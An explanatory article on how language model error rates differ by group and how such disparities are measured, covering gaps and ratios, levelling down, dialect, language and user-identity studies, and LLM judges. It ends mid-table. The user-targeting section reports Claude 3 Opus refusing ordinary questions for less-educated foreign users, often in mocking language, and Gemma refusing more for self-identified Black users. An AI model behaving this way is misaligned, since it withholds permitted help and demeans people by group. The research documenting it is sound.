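# Group disparities in language model errors: where they come from and what reduces them

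## What is a group disparity in a language model's errors, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People use these models to answer questions, summarize documents, translate and write code, and the models make mistakes in all of these tasks. A group disparity exists when the mistakes affect some groups of people more than others, for example when a model misstates facts in 8% of its summaries about women and 4% of its summaries about men. Researchers have found disparities in real systems. For example, Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2025) found them in hospital and mental-health tasks in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*.

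How many errors a model makes, how those errors are distributed across groups, and how strongly it associates groups with stereotypes are separate properties, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. Discussions of group disparities often treat them as the same thing.

### From raw text to a summariser

Suppose a newspaper wants a model to write short summaries of its articles. A developer, usually another company, first pre-trains the model on a very large corpus of web pages, books and other text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. After pre-training, the model can continue almost any text fluently. But given an article,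 it may write more of the article or a reader's comment, because it has not yet been trained to write summaries in particular.

Post-training turns the model into a general assistant that will, for example, summarise an article when asked. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on sample requests with good responses. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare two responses to the same request, and training makes the preferred one more probable.

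Adaptation is the broader term for anything that fits a pre-trained model to a use, including post-training. The newspaper could write a prompt with instructions and a few example summaries, which changes no parameters. It could fine-tune the model by training it further on a few thousand articles with summaries by the newspaper's own editors. Or it could add retrieval, in which software looks up related documents and places them in the model's input. Zhou and colleagues tried methods of all these kinds on their medical tasks, including low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added alongside them. Some summarisers are never trained as assistants. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) tested purpose-built summarisers as well as general chat models. The task a model is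 adapted for, here summarising, is called the downstream task.

### What counts as an error

A summariser produces a faithfulness hallucination when it states something that the article contradicts or does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article which reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary which says that the regulator rejected it. A factuality hallucination is a statement that is false about the world, such as a chatbot's answer that the vaccine was approved in 2009, given to someone who asked about it without supplying an article.

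*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) adopted this division because older categories, made for single-purpose systems, did not fit general models well. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also uses it, and separates factuality hallucinations that contradict established knowledge from outright fabrications. According to the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), some researchers treat the source text itself as the standard of fact, which removes the distinction between the two kinds.

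Faithfulness and factual accuracy are worth distinguishing because a summary can have one without the other. A summary that adds a true detail missing from the article is unfaithful but factual, and a summary that repeats the article's own mistake is faithful but false. Steen and Markert give an example involving gender. They gave a summariser an article that called a company executive Melissa Levin, and the summary described Levin as the company's first female executive, which the article did not say.

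### Whose errors

A group can be defined by who the text is about, who is asking, or the language or dialect of the question. If a doctor in Lagos types a question in Nigerian English about a patient in Seoul, the model might be more likely to make an error because the patient is Korean, because it has inferred that the user is Nigerian, or because the wording differs from the American English common on the web. These are different disparities, and a model could have any one without the others.

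Disparities can involve the person in the text, the user or the language, and each kind needs its own test. For the person in the text, Steen and Markert took 683 newswire documents and made 20 versions of each, changing only first names, pronouns and titles. They did this because, in the news collections they examined, articles that mostly mention men contain far more sports vocabulary, and articles that mostly mention women contain more about family. Comparing summaries of the original articles would therefore partly measure differences in topic. For the user, a tester can vary what the conversation reveals about the person asking. For language, a tester can translate or rephrase the same question.

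### Rates, gaps and ratios

The basic number is the group error rate: the share of a model's outputs about, or for, one group that are wrong. The total error rate is the average of the group error rates, with each group's share of the outputs as its weight. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, writes this for two groups as

total error = p × (error rate of group b) + (1 − p) × (error rate of everyone else),

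where p is the fraction of cases that belong to group b. The weights matter a great deal for small groups. Say that 5% of a newspaper's articles concern members of a minority, and that the summariser errs in 40% of those and in 10% of the rest. Total error is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%. Halving the minority's error rate lowers the total by one percentage point. So does cutting everyone else's rate from 10% to about 9%. A developer who tracks only the total has no reason to begin with the minority.

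Several measures describe group disparities in errors. The absolute gap is the higher group error rate minus the lower one, in percentage points, and the ratio is the higher rate divided by the lower. A group's share of all errors is its number of errors divided by the total across all groups. Worst-group error is the highest group error rate.

A group disparity can be measured as the difference between two groups' error rates or as their ratio, and the same change can reduce one while increasing the other. Suppose a summariser makes errors in 100 of 1,000 summaries about group A and 200 of 1,000 about group B. The developer then changes the training, and the number of summaries with errors falls to 20 for group A and 80 for group B. The difference falls from 10 to 6 percentage points, but the ratio of group B's error rate to group A's rises from 2 to 4.

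| Measure | Before | After | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group error rates | A 10%, B 20% | A 2%, B 8% | How far a member of either group can rely on the model |
| Total error | 300 errors (15%) | 100 errors (5%) | How much harm, or correction work, there is overall |
| Worst-group error | 20% | 8% | Whether the model is good enough for the people it serves worst |
| Absolute gap | 10 points | 6 points | How many extra errors per 100 summaries group B bears |
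| Ratio, B to A | 2 | 4 | How many times likelier an error is for group B |
| B's share of all errors | 67% | 80% | Who bears the errors that remain |

Both groups now have lower error rates, and the gap between them has narrowed because both rates are now small. But an error is now four times as likely for group B as for group A, up from twice as likely, because A's errors fell by 80% and B's by only 60%. As Than shows, the new ratio equals the old ratio times the fraction of B's errors that remain, divided by the fraction of A's that remain: 2 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 4.

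Epidemiologists have found that the difference between two groups' rates can move in the opposite direction from the ratio. Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, compared deaths from prostate cancer among Black and white men in the United States. Between 1990 and 2005, the difference in death rates fell from 42.3 to 31.3 per 100,000, while the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38. When obesity rose among American men with little education and among those with more, the difference grew from 5.2 to 7 points, while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41. Similarly, a change that makes a language model worse for everyone could make its error ratio look better.

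### Which measure to believe

Than argues for using the ratio. Error rates of 51% and 50% differ by one point, as do rates of 2% and 1%, but in the second pair one group's error rate is twice the other's. On this view, the absolute gap understates unfairness wherever errors are rare. Harper and colleagues, however, argue that looking only at the ratio means taking the position that equality matters regardless of how anyone is actually faring. They imagine the two prostate cancer rates falling to 1.0 and 2.2 per 100,000. Almost anybody would call that a triumph, but the ratio alone would show no progress since 1990. Asada (2010), in *On the choice of absolute or relative inequality measures*, disputes this moral reading, arguing that within a single population, an analyst who cares only about inequality can use either measure.

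Ratios also have a technical drawback, which is that they tend to grow as an outcome becomes rarer, as Scanlan (2014) points out in *Race and Mortality Revisited*. This matters for language models because their error rates keep falling. In Scanlan's example, 20% of one group and 37% of another fail a test, a ratio of 1.85. If the pass mark is lowered until only 5% of the better-scoring group fail, and scores follow a bell curve, about 13% of the other group will fail. The ratio of failure rates is then 2.60, though nobody's ability has changed, while the ratio of pass rates has moved towards equality, from 1.27 to 1.09.

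Under the same bell-curve assumption, if the change to the summariser had made errors rarer but kept the distance between the two groups' curves fixed, a drop from 10% to 2% for group A would have meant a drop from 20% to about 5.3% for group B, a ratio of roughly 2.7. B's rate actually fell only to 8%, which makes the ratio 4. So the rarity of errors explains part of the ratio's rise from 2 to 4, and the rest reflects a weaker improvement for B.

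The measured disparity also depends on whether one compares errors or correct answers. US employment regulators use a four-fifths rule, which compares good outcomes. A selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (Narla, 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*). If the rule is applied by analogy to correct summaries, the ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 80/90, or 0.89, before the change and 92/98, or 0.94, after it. The model passes both times and appears to become fairer, even though the ratio of error rates doubled.

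Readers' judgments of whether a disparity has grown can depend on which measure they see. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* (Harper, King and Young, 2013) reports an experiment in which 40 students compared death rates for two imaginary populations before and after a health programme. In scenarios where the difference between the rates fell but their ratio rose, students who saw only the raw rates judged that inequality had grown about a third of the time. The share was 70% when a graph of the ratio was added, and 25% when a graph of the difference was added.

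It is sensible to publish each group's error rate along with the differences and ratios between them. Face recognition, an older field with the same problem, already does roughly this. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) note in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* that the international standard for biometric systems calls for differences and ratios and does not prescribe a single score. The tables in *FRTE Demographics*, from the US standards institute NIST, list each algorithm's best and worst group error rates and the ratio between them, along with several other summaries.

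Öztürk and colleagues also warn against reading any measure of spread without the overall error level. They tested models that judge whether two photographs show the same person, and computed the Gini coefficient of the groups' false match rates, which is 0 when every group has the same rate and approaches 1 when one group has nearly all the errors. The most accurate model, with an overall error of about 5% on one benchmark, had a Gini coefficient of 0.092 across ethnic groups. A model with an error of about 34% appeared fairer, with a coefficient of 0.059, because it performed badly for every group.

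Ratios become unstable as the lower error rate nears zero. One error against four in 1,000 answers also gives a ratio of 4, but a handful of different answers could erase it. Than sets a minimum value for the denominator so that two negligible rates don't produce an alarming ratio. Even in the summariser example, with 20 and 80 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.5 to 6.5. Small groups also make the results noisier. Narla applied one fairness correction to 14 combinations of model and dataset with large initial gaps, and it failed to help in five of them. Each of those five results reversed under one of two checks, either requiring a minimum group size or setting the correction's thresholds on held-out data.

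### Two measures from classification

Much of the fairness literature concerns systems that make yes-or-no predictions, and work on language models often uses two measures from it. Zhou and colleagues define both by comparing one group with everyone else.

The demographic parity difference is the probability that the model predicts the favourable outcome for members of the group, minus the same probability for everyone else. It doesn't measure error, because it ignores the correct answer. A model that predicts death within a year more often for patients over 90 than for younger ones will show a large difference, and may be right. Steen and Markert show how badly this kind of measurement can mislead. They built a deliberately sexist summariser, which picked the sentences with the most male words from sports stories and the most female words from family stories, and compared the proportion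 of male and female words in its output with an even split. On one news collection it scored 0.02, where 0 is perfect balance, while picking sentences at random scored 0.15. The articles mentioned men more often, and the sexist selection happened to offset that.

The equal opportunity difference does use the correct answer. It takes only the cases whose true label is favourable and compares how often the model identifies them correctly inside and outside the group. The result therefore depends on which label counts as favourable. Zhou and colleagues count low mortality risk as favourable, so their measure compares how often the model correctly predicts low risk for patients who survive. It leaves out patients who die after the model predicts low risk. For open-ended exam questions, which have no favourable label, they report accuracy for each group instead, and the same approach suits summaries.

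### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-served group gets better results or because the better-served group gets worse ones. The second is called levelling down. If the developer of the improved summariser deliberately worsened its summaries about group A until they also contained 80 errors, the gap would be zero, the ratio would be 1 and each group would have half of the errors. But total errors would rise from 100 to 160, and group B would be no better off. Worst-group error would stay at 8%, which is one argument for reporting it.

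Equalizing a model's errors across groups can worsen results for the better-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Engineers can relabel borderline Black patients from low risk to high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Once the false alarms become intolerable, the only way to close the remaining gap is to relabel some white patients from high risk to low, so that more of their cancers are missed. Standard methods routinely do this because they look for the most accurate model that satisfies equality, and changing borderline cases in both groups reduces accuracy the least. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, parity came partly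 from worse results for the better-served group.

Philosophers call this the levelling down objection. If equality were all that mattered, a world in which everyone is equally badly off would be preferable to one in which some people are better off, which seems absurd when the change helps no one. Few egalitarians accept that conclusion. Most reply that they also value welfare, so they can judge the levelled-down world worse overall. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow levelling down in exceptional cases. A college that cannot afford to fund women's sport as well as it has long funded men's may have to cut the men's budget, and an Oregon county once temporarily suspended all marriage licences in support of same-sex couples. But sports teams compete for limited money, whereas detecting one patient's cancer does not reduce the chance of detecting another's. Accurate summaries seem closer to the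 cancer case. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose that developers set a minimum level of performance that every group must reach.

Sometimes the only way to equalize error rates is to raise the rate for the group with fewer errors. Than proves that if even the best possible model makes some errors on one group, any model with equal error rates must have a total error at least that high. If 8% were the lowest rate achievable for group B, equality would require a rate of at least 8% for group A as well. It therefore matters whether better data could bring group B's rate below 8%.

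### Bias inside the model and bias in its results

All of this concerns what a model produces in use. *Fair Enough* calls a performance disparity between groups on a downstream task extrinsic bias, and sets it against intrinsic bias, a skew in the model's internal representations of text (*Fair Enough* (2023) is a paper on how to evaluate fairness in language processing). Researchers measure intrinsic bias before the model is adapted to a task. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) sorts the methods into two families. Similarity-based methods use the fact that a model represents words as lists of numbers, and check, for instance, whether women's names lie closer to family words than men's names do. Probability-based methods compare how likely the model makes "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "the nurse said that". (Some writers on hallucination also say "intrinsic"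 and "extrinsic", but they mean roughly a conflict with the given text and a conflict with the outside world.)

Extrinsic measures capture what reaches users, but they describe the whole system at once, as *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) observes, so they give little indication of which component is at fault. Intrinsic measures isolate the language model but don't show what happens downstream. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found no reliable correlation between the two kinds of measure.

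A stereotype score measures a model's associations, not its error rate. "The engineer said that" has no correct next word, so a model that continues it with "he" 80% of the time has a skewed association but has made no mistake. The same model may correctly use "she" in every summary of an article about an engineer who is a woman. Another model might use "he" and "she" equally often and still get people's nationality wrong whenever their names were rare in its training data.

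## Which groups meet more errors, and how large are the gaps?

The largest gaps that recur across several models are between languages. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, asked six models for biographies of famous people. About 28% of the facts in the English biographies had no support in Wikipedia, compared with about 52% in languages such as Bengali and Swahili. Gaps between users range from zero to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the model and on how researchers describe the user. Gaps between standard American English and other dialects are mostly a few points, though one team measured gaps above 10. Models have made more errors about women in some tests and more about men in others.

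### Users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested whether models answer the same question less well for some people than for others. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B, all from 2024. Each model answered 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All the questions were multiple-choice. The models answered them with a short autobiography of the user placed before each question, and also with no biography for comparison. One biography was of Dr. Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another was of Alexei, a villager from Russia who likes fishing, had little schooling and writes in broken English.

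One of the experiments varied only education and country, and kept the hobbies and most of the wording the same. It gave these results on the science questions:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% correct | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
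| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Claude did about as well for the educated Iranian as for the educated American and slightly worse for the less-educated American, but its accuracy for the less-educated Iranian was 26 points lower than with no biography. Llama did worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so its drop is not specific to disadvantaged users. On TruthfulQA, Claude's accuracy for the less-educated Iranian fell from 78.2% to 66.2%, while Llama's rose from 44.1% to 50.1%.

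Accuracy here is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, so refusals and wrong answers both lower it. Claude refused 3.6% of questions when given no biography, between 3.0% and 3.8% for Americans and educated foreigners, and 10.9% for less-educated foreigners. Its accuracy for five less-educated users from Iran and China averages about 76% over the two question sets, against 87% with no biography. If Claude refused these five users at the 10.9% average for less-educated foreigners, its wrong answers rose from about 9.5% to 13.5% of questions, and refusals account for roughly two thirds of the drop in accuracy.

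GPT-4 refused fewer than 0.2% of questions for any kind of user, so almost all of its failures were wrong answers. In a further experiment with six less-educated users, a man and a woman from each of the United States, Iran and China, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 96.2% to between 93.1% and 94.1%. The drop is small in percentage points, but it means about 1.6 to 1.8 times as many errors. Accuracy fell about as much for the American users as for the Iranian users.

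The wording of a biography can affect a model's score as much as the group it represents. In that further experiment, Claude scored about 80% for less-educated Iranians, 10 points higher than in the table above. Llama scored 67.4% for the educated American in the table, but 89.1% and 90.2% for two educated Americans whose biographies the researchers had adapted from the web pages of real doctoral students. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between biographies of real people and synthetic ones, but this gap of about 22 points within one kind of user is about as large as the biggest gaps between kinds of user. Separating the two effects would take many biographies per group.

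Some of the refusals withheld ordinary information. Claude declined to tell a less-educated foreign user on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, but answered correctly for other users. It also refused to answer some questions from less-educated foreign users about nuclear power, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined refusals by hand, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less-educated users and under 1% of its responses to highly educated users. A mocking reply could still be accurate, as in one to Alexei that imitated broken English but correctly identified a bar graph.

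GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that language models tend to caricature the people they portray. People also rarely introduce themselves at length before asking a science question. The closest everyday equivalent is ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details about a user from one conversation to the next. More often, the only information a model has about a user is their writing.

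In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in a dialect. They gave two newer models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and asked for a one-sentence completion. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others the user gave no identity, and the instruction was in standard English, African American English or Singaporean English. Qwen never refused. Compared with when the user claimed to be white, Gemma refused 7.5 percentage points more often when he claimed to be Black and 1.8 points less often when he claimed to be Singaporean. Its refusal rates for instructions in African American English and standard English differed by only 0.6 points.

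Haq and Saldías attribute the pattern to safety training that reacts to explicit identity words. However, only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright policy refusals. The rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt, which may mean that Gemma did not recognize an unfinished sentence as a complete task. The three self-descriptions differed by a single word, so the difference in refusals between them still came from the stated identity. The comparison between stating an identity and using a dialect is less controlled, because only the self-descriptions also gave an occupation.

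In the same experiment, Haq and Saldías scored how similar each completion was to the original Wikipedia text. The score was lower by less than 0.01, on a scale that tops out at 1, for users who said they were Black or Singaporean. This doesn't give an error rate for the answers, because similarity to the original doesn't determine whether a completion is true.

*ConsistencyAI*, a benchmark by Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), has the same limitation because it measures how similar a model's answers are, not whether they are correct. A model that gave everyone the same false answer would get a perfect score. In November 2025, the team asked 25 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, for five facts on each of 15 topics, on behalf of 100 imaginary Americans. For 20 of the models, answers to different people were less similar than repeated answers to the same person, although the repeated answers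 covered only one topic and one person. Some of the differences may help the user. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave people under 21 simpler explanations of border security, with analogies such as showing a library card.

### Dialects of English

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, spoken mainly by Black Americans. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software that applies grammatical rules to rewrite exam questions in this variety and five others. In African American English, for example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". The answer options stayed in standard English. Three models, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, then answered both versions. One of the three question sets was MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions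 on 57 subjects.

Pan and colleagues focus on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. On these MMLU questions, accuracy in African American English was 15.6 points lower for Gemma and 7.7 points lower for each of the other two models. Accuracy on the selected questions starts at 100%, so it can only fall. The selection leaves out questions that the model got wrong in standard English but right in African American English.

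The same thing would happen if a school retested only the students who had passed an exam. Some would fail the second time, even if the two exams were equally hard, because a few had passed by luck. Luck matters a great deal for Gemma 2B because it got only 34.1% of the MMLU questions right in standard English, and guessing among four options would get 25%.

In an appendix, Pan and colleagues also report accuracy over all the questions. On MMLU, the change from standard to African American English is then a gain of 0.1 points for Gemma, a loss of 1.6 for Mistral and a loss of 1.8 for GPT-4o-mini. From their percentages one can work out roughly how many of the 11,672 questions changed in each direction:

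| Model | Right only in standard English | Right only in African American English | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 590 | 610 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | 520 | 340 | −180 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 620 | 410 | −210 |

For Gemma, gains and losses cancel out. The other two models lost more answers than they gained, but their dialect gap was about a quarter of the size measured on the selected questions. Pan and colleagues preferred the selected questions because the model can answer them, and someone who loses such an answer has been badly served. That reasonably describes one person's experience with one question, but measuring the gap between groups this way leaves out the questions on which the dialect's speakers did better.

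Comparing different sets of questions can also create a gap. In the main results for Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans, GPT-4o-mini loses 6.1 points on MMLU. That loss is the difference between its score on the 6,772 questions that the software changed and its score on the full set in standard English, and the changed questions were harder to begin with. When both versions cover the full set, the loss is 0.7 points.

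Across full question sets, accuracy fell most for Singaporean English, by up to 5.6 points on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, and by up to 2.8 on MMLU. On BoolQ, it fell by up to 4.2 points for Indian English and up to 3.5 for African American English. A few grammatical features caused much of the loss. Using "it" where standard English has "there", as in "How many kcal is it in one gram of ethanol?", lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions where the rule applied. Replacing "you" with "y'all" lowered it by 1.3.

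Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, which did not select questions by whether the model had answered them correctly. They had a language model rewrite 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic questions in African American English, and asked seven models to reason step by step before answering. On the rewritten questions, average accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.4% in the social sciences, from 65.7% to 55.4% in the humanities, from 64.4% to 57.1% in science and mathematics, and from 47.0% to 43.2% in logic. (The paper's figure of 15.5% for the social sciences expresses the drop of about 11 percentage points as a relative fall.) GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate of the seven, got 28.9% of the social science questions wrong in African American English, nearly twice its 14.7% error rate on the original versions.

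Both teams tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It lost 1.6 points on MMLU in Pan's test and between 3.8 and 6.4 points, depending on the subject area, in Zhou's. Part of the difference is probably due to how the teams converted the questions. Zhou's team used a language model, which rewrites more freely than Pan's rule-based software and may change what a question means. When Zhou, Wan and colleagues converted their questions back to standard English, they measured 93.7% semantic equivalence with the originals, so altered questions could account for some of the gap. However, native speakers rated the rewritten sentences 8 out of 10 for realism on average. Pan and colleagues point out that other researchers have found larger drops with text written by people than with text from Pan's software, so Pan's figures may be too low.

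### Other languages

To compare languages, Chataigner and colleagues asked language models for biographies of 485 notable people in 19 languages. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen2 and Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere. Mistral 7B then split each biography into single-fact statements and checked each statement against a Wikipedia article. The score, called FActScore, is the percentage of statements that the article supports, with a penalty for biographies with very few statements.

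The researchers grouped the languages by their share of a large web corpus. The top group contains only English. The lowest group contains Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese, which are scarce on the web despite being widely spoken (Bengali has 273 million speakers). Average scores over the six models were as follows.

| Languages | Asked in the language, checked against English Wikipedia | Asked in the language, checked against that language's Wikipedia | Asked in English, checked against English Wikipedia |
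|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% | 73.7% |
| High-resource, such as French and Chinese | 69.3% | 58.5% | 70.2% |
| Medium-resource, such as Arabic and Hindi | 61.3% | 47.8% | 64.7% |
| Low-resource, such as Bengali and Swahili | 47.6% | 44.4% | 56.9% |

In the first column, English scores 24 points higher than the low-resource languages, where statements are nearly twice as likely to be unsupported. Biographies in the low-resource languages are also much shorter, averaging about 34 statements against 82 in English. Multiplying these averages by the scores gives about 59 supported statements per biography in English and 16 in the low-resource languages. The shorter biographies contain slightly fewer unsupported statements, roughly 18 against 23, so counting errors per biography would make them look more accurate than the English ones.

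The second column scores the same model-written biographies as the first and changes only the reference text, which lowers the score for medium-resource languages by 13.5 points. Wikipedia's articles differ between languages, and a shorter article supports fewer statements. The checking model may also work less well outside English. Part of the apparent gap between languages therefore comes from the way errors are measured. Chataigner and colleagues consider the method in the first column the most suitable because it keeps the requests in their original languages.

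Speakers of low-resource languages got more accurate biographies when they wrote their request in English and asked for an answer in their own language (third column). This raised the score by 9 points, but it only helps people who know English, and the models replied in the wrong language more often.

The test could overstate how well models do in low-resource languages. Chataigner and colleagues excluded answers in the wrong language, which removed most of the answers for Malay and Javanese. They also chose people with Wikipedia articles in all 19 languages, many of them American, and models probably know more about such people than about a regional politician. Scores varied widely within every group of languages. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, and Qwen2 72B did best overall, but even the larger models scored lower in low-resource languages.

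### People the text is about

Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to name the founders of companies on a Forbes list, the winners of the Oscars for best actor and actress, and Nobel laureates. They asked each question five times and counted how often the model failed to give the right name. With the models at their least random setting, the miss rates were:

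| People | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel laureates | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

GPT-3.5 missed actresses more often than actors, and male laureates more often than female ones. Fame is a likely reason, since the female laureates had on average 260% more Google search results than the male ones, while the actresses had 17% fewer than the actors. Separate tests of laureates and actors would have suggested opposite gender biases.

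GPT-4 made far fewer errors than GPT-3.5. The gap between actresses and actors fell from 8.3 points to a statistically insignificant 0.8 points. For laureates, the gap fell from 11.1 points to 2.3, but the ratio of men's miss rate to women's rose from about 1.5 to 2.2, the same pattern as in the death rates from prostate cancer.

A model asked to name a company's founder can miss by giving a false name or by declining to answer. GPT-4 missed women slightly less often than men, but it was more likely to give a false name when the founder was a woman and to decline to answer when the founder was a man. The false names also skewed toward men. Women founded more than half of the law and policy companies on the list, but only about 20% of the names that the models produced for that industry were female.

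These tests require a model to recall facts about well-known people. A model summarising an article is given the facts but can still get them wrong, for example by giving a person with an Asian name the wrong nationality.

### When another model is the judge

Unlike exam questions, open-ended advice has no answer key, so researchers often use another language model as a judge to find the errors. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, tested whether the choice of judge affects the conclusions. They generated mental-health questions from imaginary patients who differed in gender, race, medical history and writing style. Three models gave about 29,000 answers. Three judges, Llama3-ChatQA 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 13B, checked the answers for false statements and harmful omissions. They also recorded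 whether each answer recommended managing the problem at home, visiting a clinic, or getting a test or referral.

The judges rarely agreed beyond what chance would produce. Liu and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Many researchers require at least 0.6 from human annotators, but the average between these judges was 0.118. On tests and referrals, the Llama and OLMo judges gave the same verdict 97.6% of the time, yet kappa was 0.000 because both almost always answered no. If one judge always answers no and the other answers yes 2.4% of the time, they agree on 97.6% of answers even though they never both answer yes.

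Two judge models, OLMo and Qwen, even gave opposite results for the same answers, and both results were statistically significant. The answers came from the Llama model, in response to prompts written in an eighth-grade style with either few or many details. By OLMo's judgments, Llama recommended a clinic visit more often to patients who gave few details, while by Qwen's it did so less often. Statistical significance shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to which answers were sampled, but it doesn't rule out a judge that systematically reads one style differently from another.

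The reversal concerned writing style. For the three kinds of treatment advice, Liu and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or race with any judge. Across the whole project, they report that significant differences between styles, genders or races appeared only with particular pairs of answering model and judge. A team using one of those pairs could have published a demographic gap that would not have appeared with another judge. All the judges were small models, and stronger ones might agree more. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree.

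The problem affects the studies above to different degrees. The tests of users and dialects by Poole-Dayan, Pan and Zhou compare the model's choice with an answer key, and Rhue's compares surnames, so none of them needs a judge to decide what is true. The language comparison uses Mistral 7B to judge whether Wikipedia supports a statement. On English biographies, Mistral's scores differed from those of human annotators by 9 to 11 points, and Chataigner and colleagues had no human annotations in other languages to test it against. The 2.5-point gap between English and the high-resource languages is well within that margin, while the 24-point gap between English and the low-resource languages exceeds it, although its exact size is uncertain.

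## Why do summaries give people with Asian names the wrong nationality?

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took short biographies that state a person's nationality, replaced the person's name with one from another country, and had language models summarise the result. One of the models, BART, gave the person the nationality that matched the new name in 27% of summaries when the name was Asian, and in 3% when it came from the Americas. BART probably did this because it had learned to associate names with countries in pre-training, and it sometimes followed that association instead of the text. The evidence for the link to pre-training is a correlation across about fifteen countries, which doesn't establish cause.

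### Swapping the names

The researchers collected the opening sections of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 politicians, scientists, musicians and other notable people. Each section gives the person's full name and nationality. The researchers replaced every mention of the name with the name of someone from another country and left the rest of the text unchanged.

One biography is of Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who won the French 100 metres title five times. After the swap, the athlete is called Naoki Tsukahara but is still from France and a French champion. In BART's summary, Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. The biography mentions neither Tokyo nor any parents, so this is a faithfulness hallucination.

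For each combination of original country and new country, the researchers sampled about 400 altered biographies. Their country-by-country results for BART cover 14 countries, or 182 combinations and close to 73,000 summaries. A summary counted as an error if it mentioned the country the new name came from instead of the one in the text.

This count leaves out some wrong nationalities. If BART described a Frenchman with a Tanzanian name as Kenyan, that would not count as an error, because the name came from Tanzania, not Kenya. Low error rates for some countries may therefore mean only that BART did not link names from those countries to the right country.

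The test also covers only people whose nationality differs from the one their name suggests, so the 27% figure is not an estimate of how often summaries misstate the nationality of people with Asian names in general. A model that guesses nationality from names will usually be right about a Japanese athlete with a Japanese name. In real news articles, the mistake would mostly affect immigrants, their descendants and people adopted from abroad.

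### Which names and which biographies

The other model in the study was PEGASUS. Both models had been fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Their error rates by the origin of the inserted name were:

| Origin of the new name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (China, Japan, Korea, Vietnam) | 27.10% | 4.57% |
| Europe (Britain, Finland, France, Germany) | 13.08% | 1.37% |
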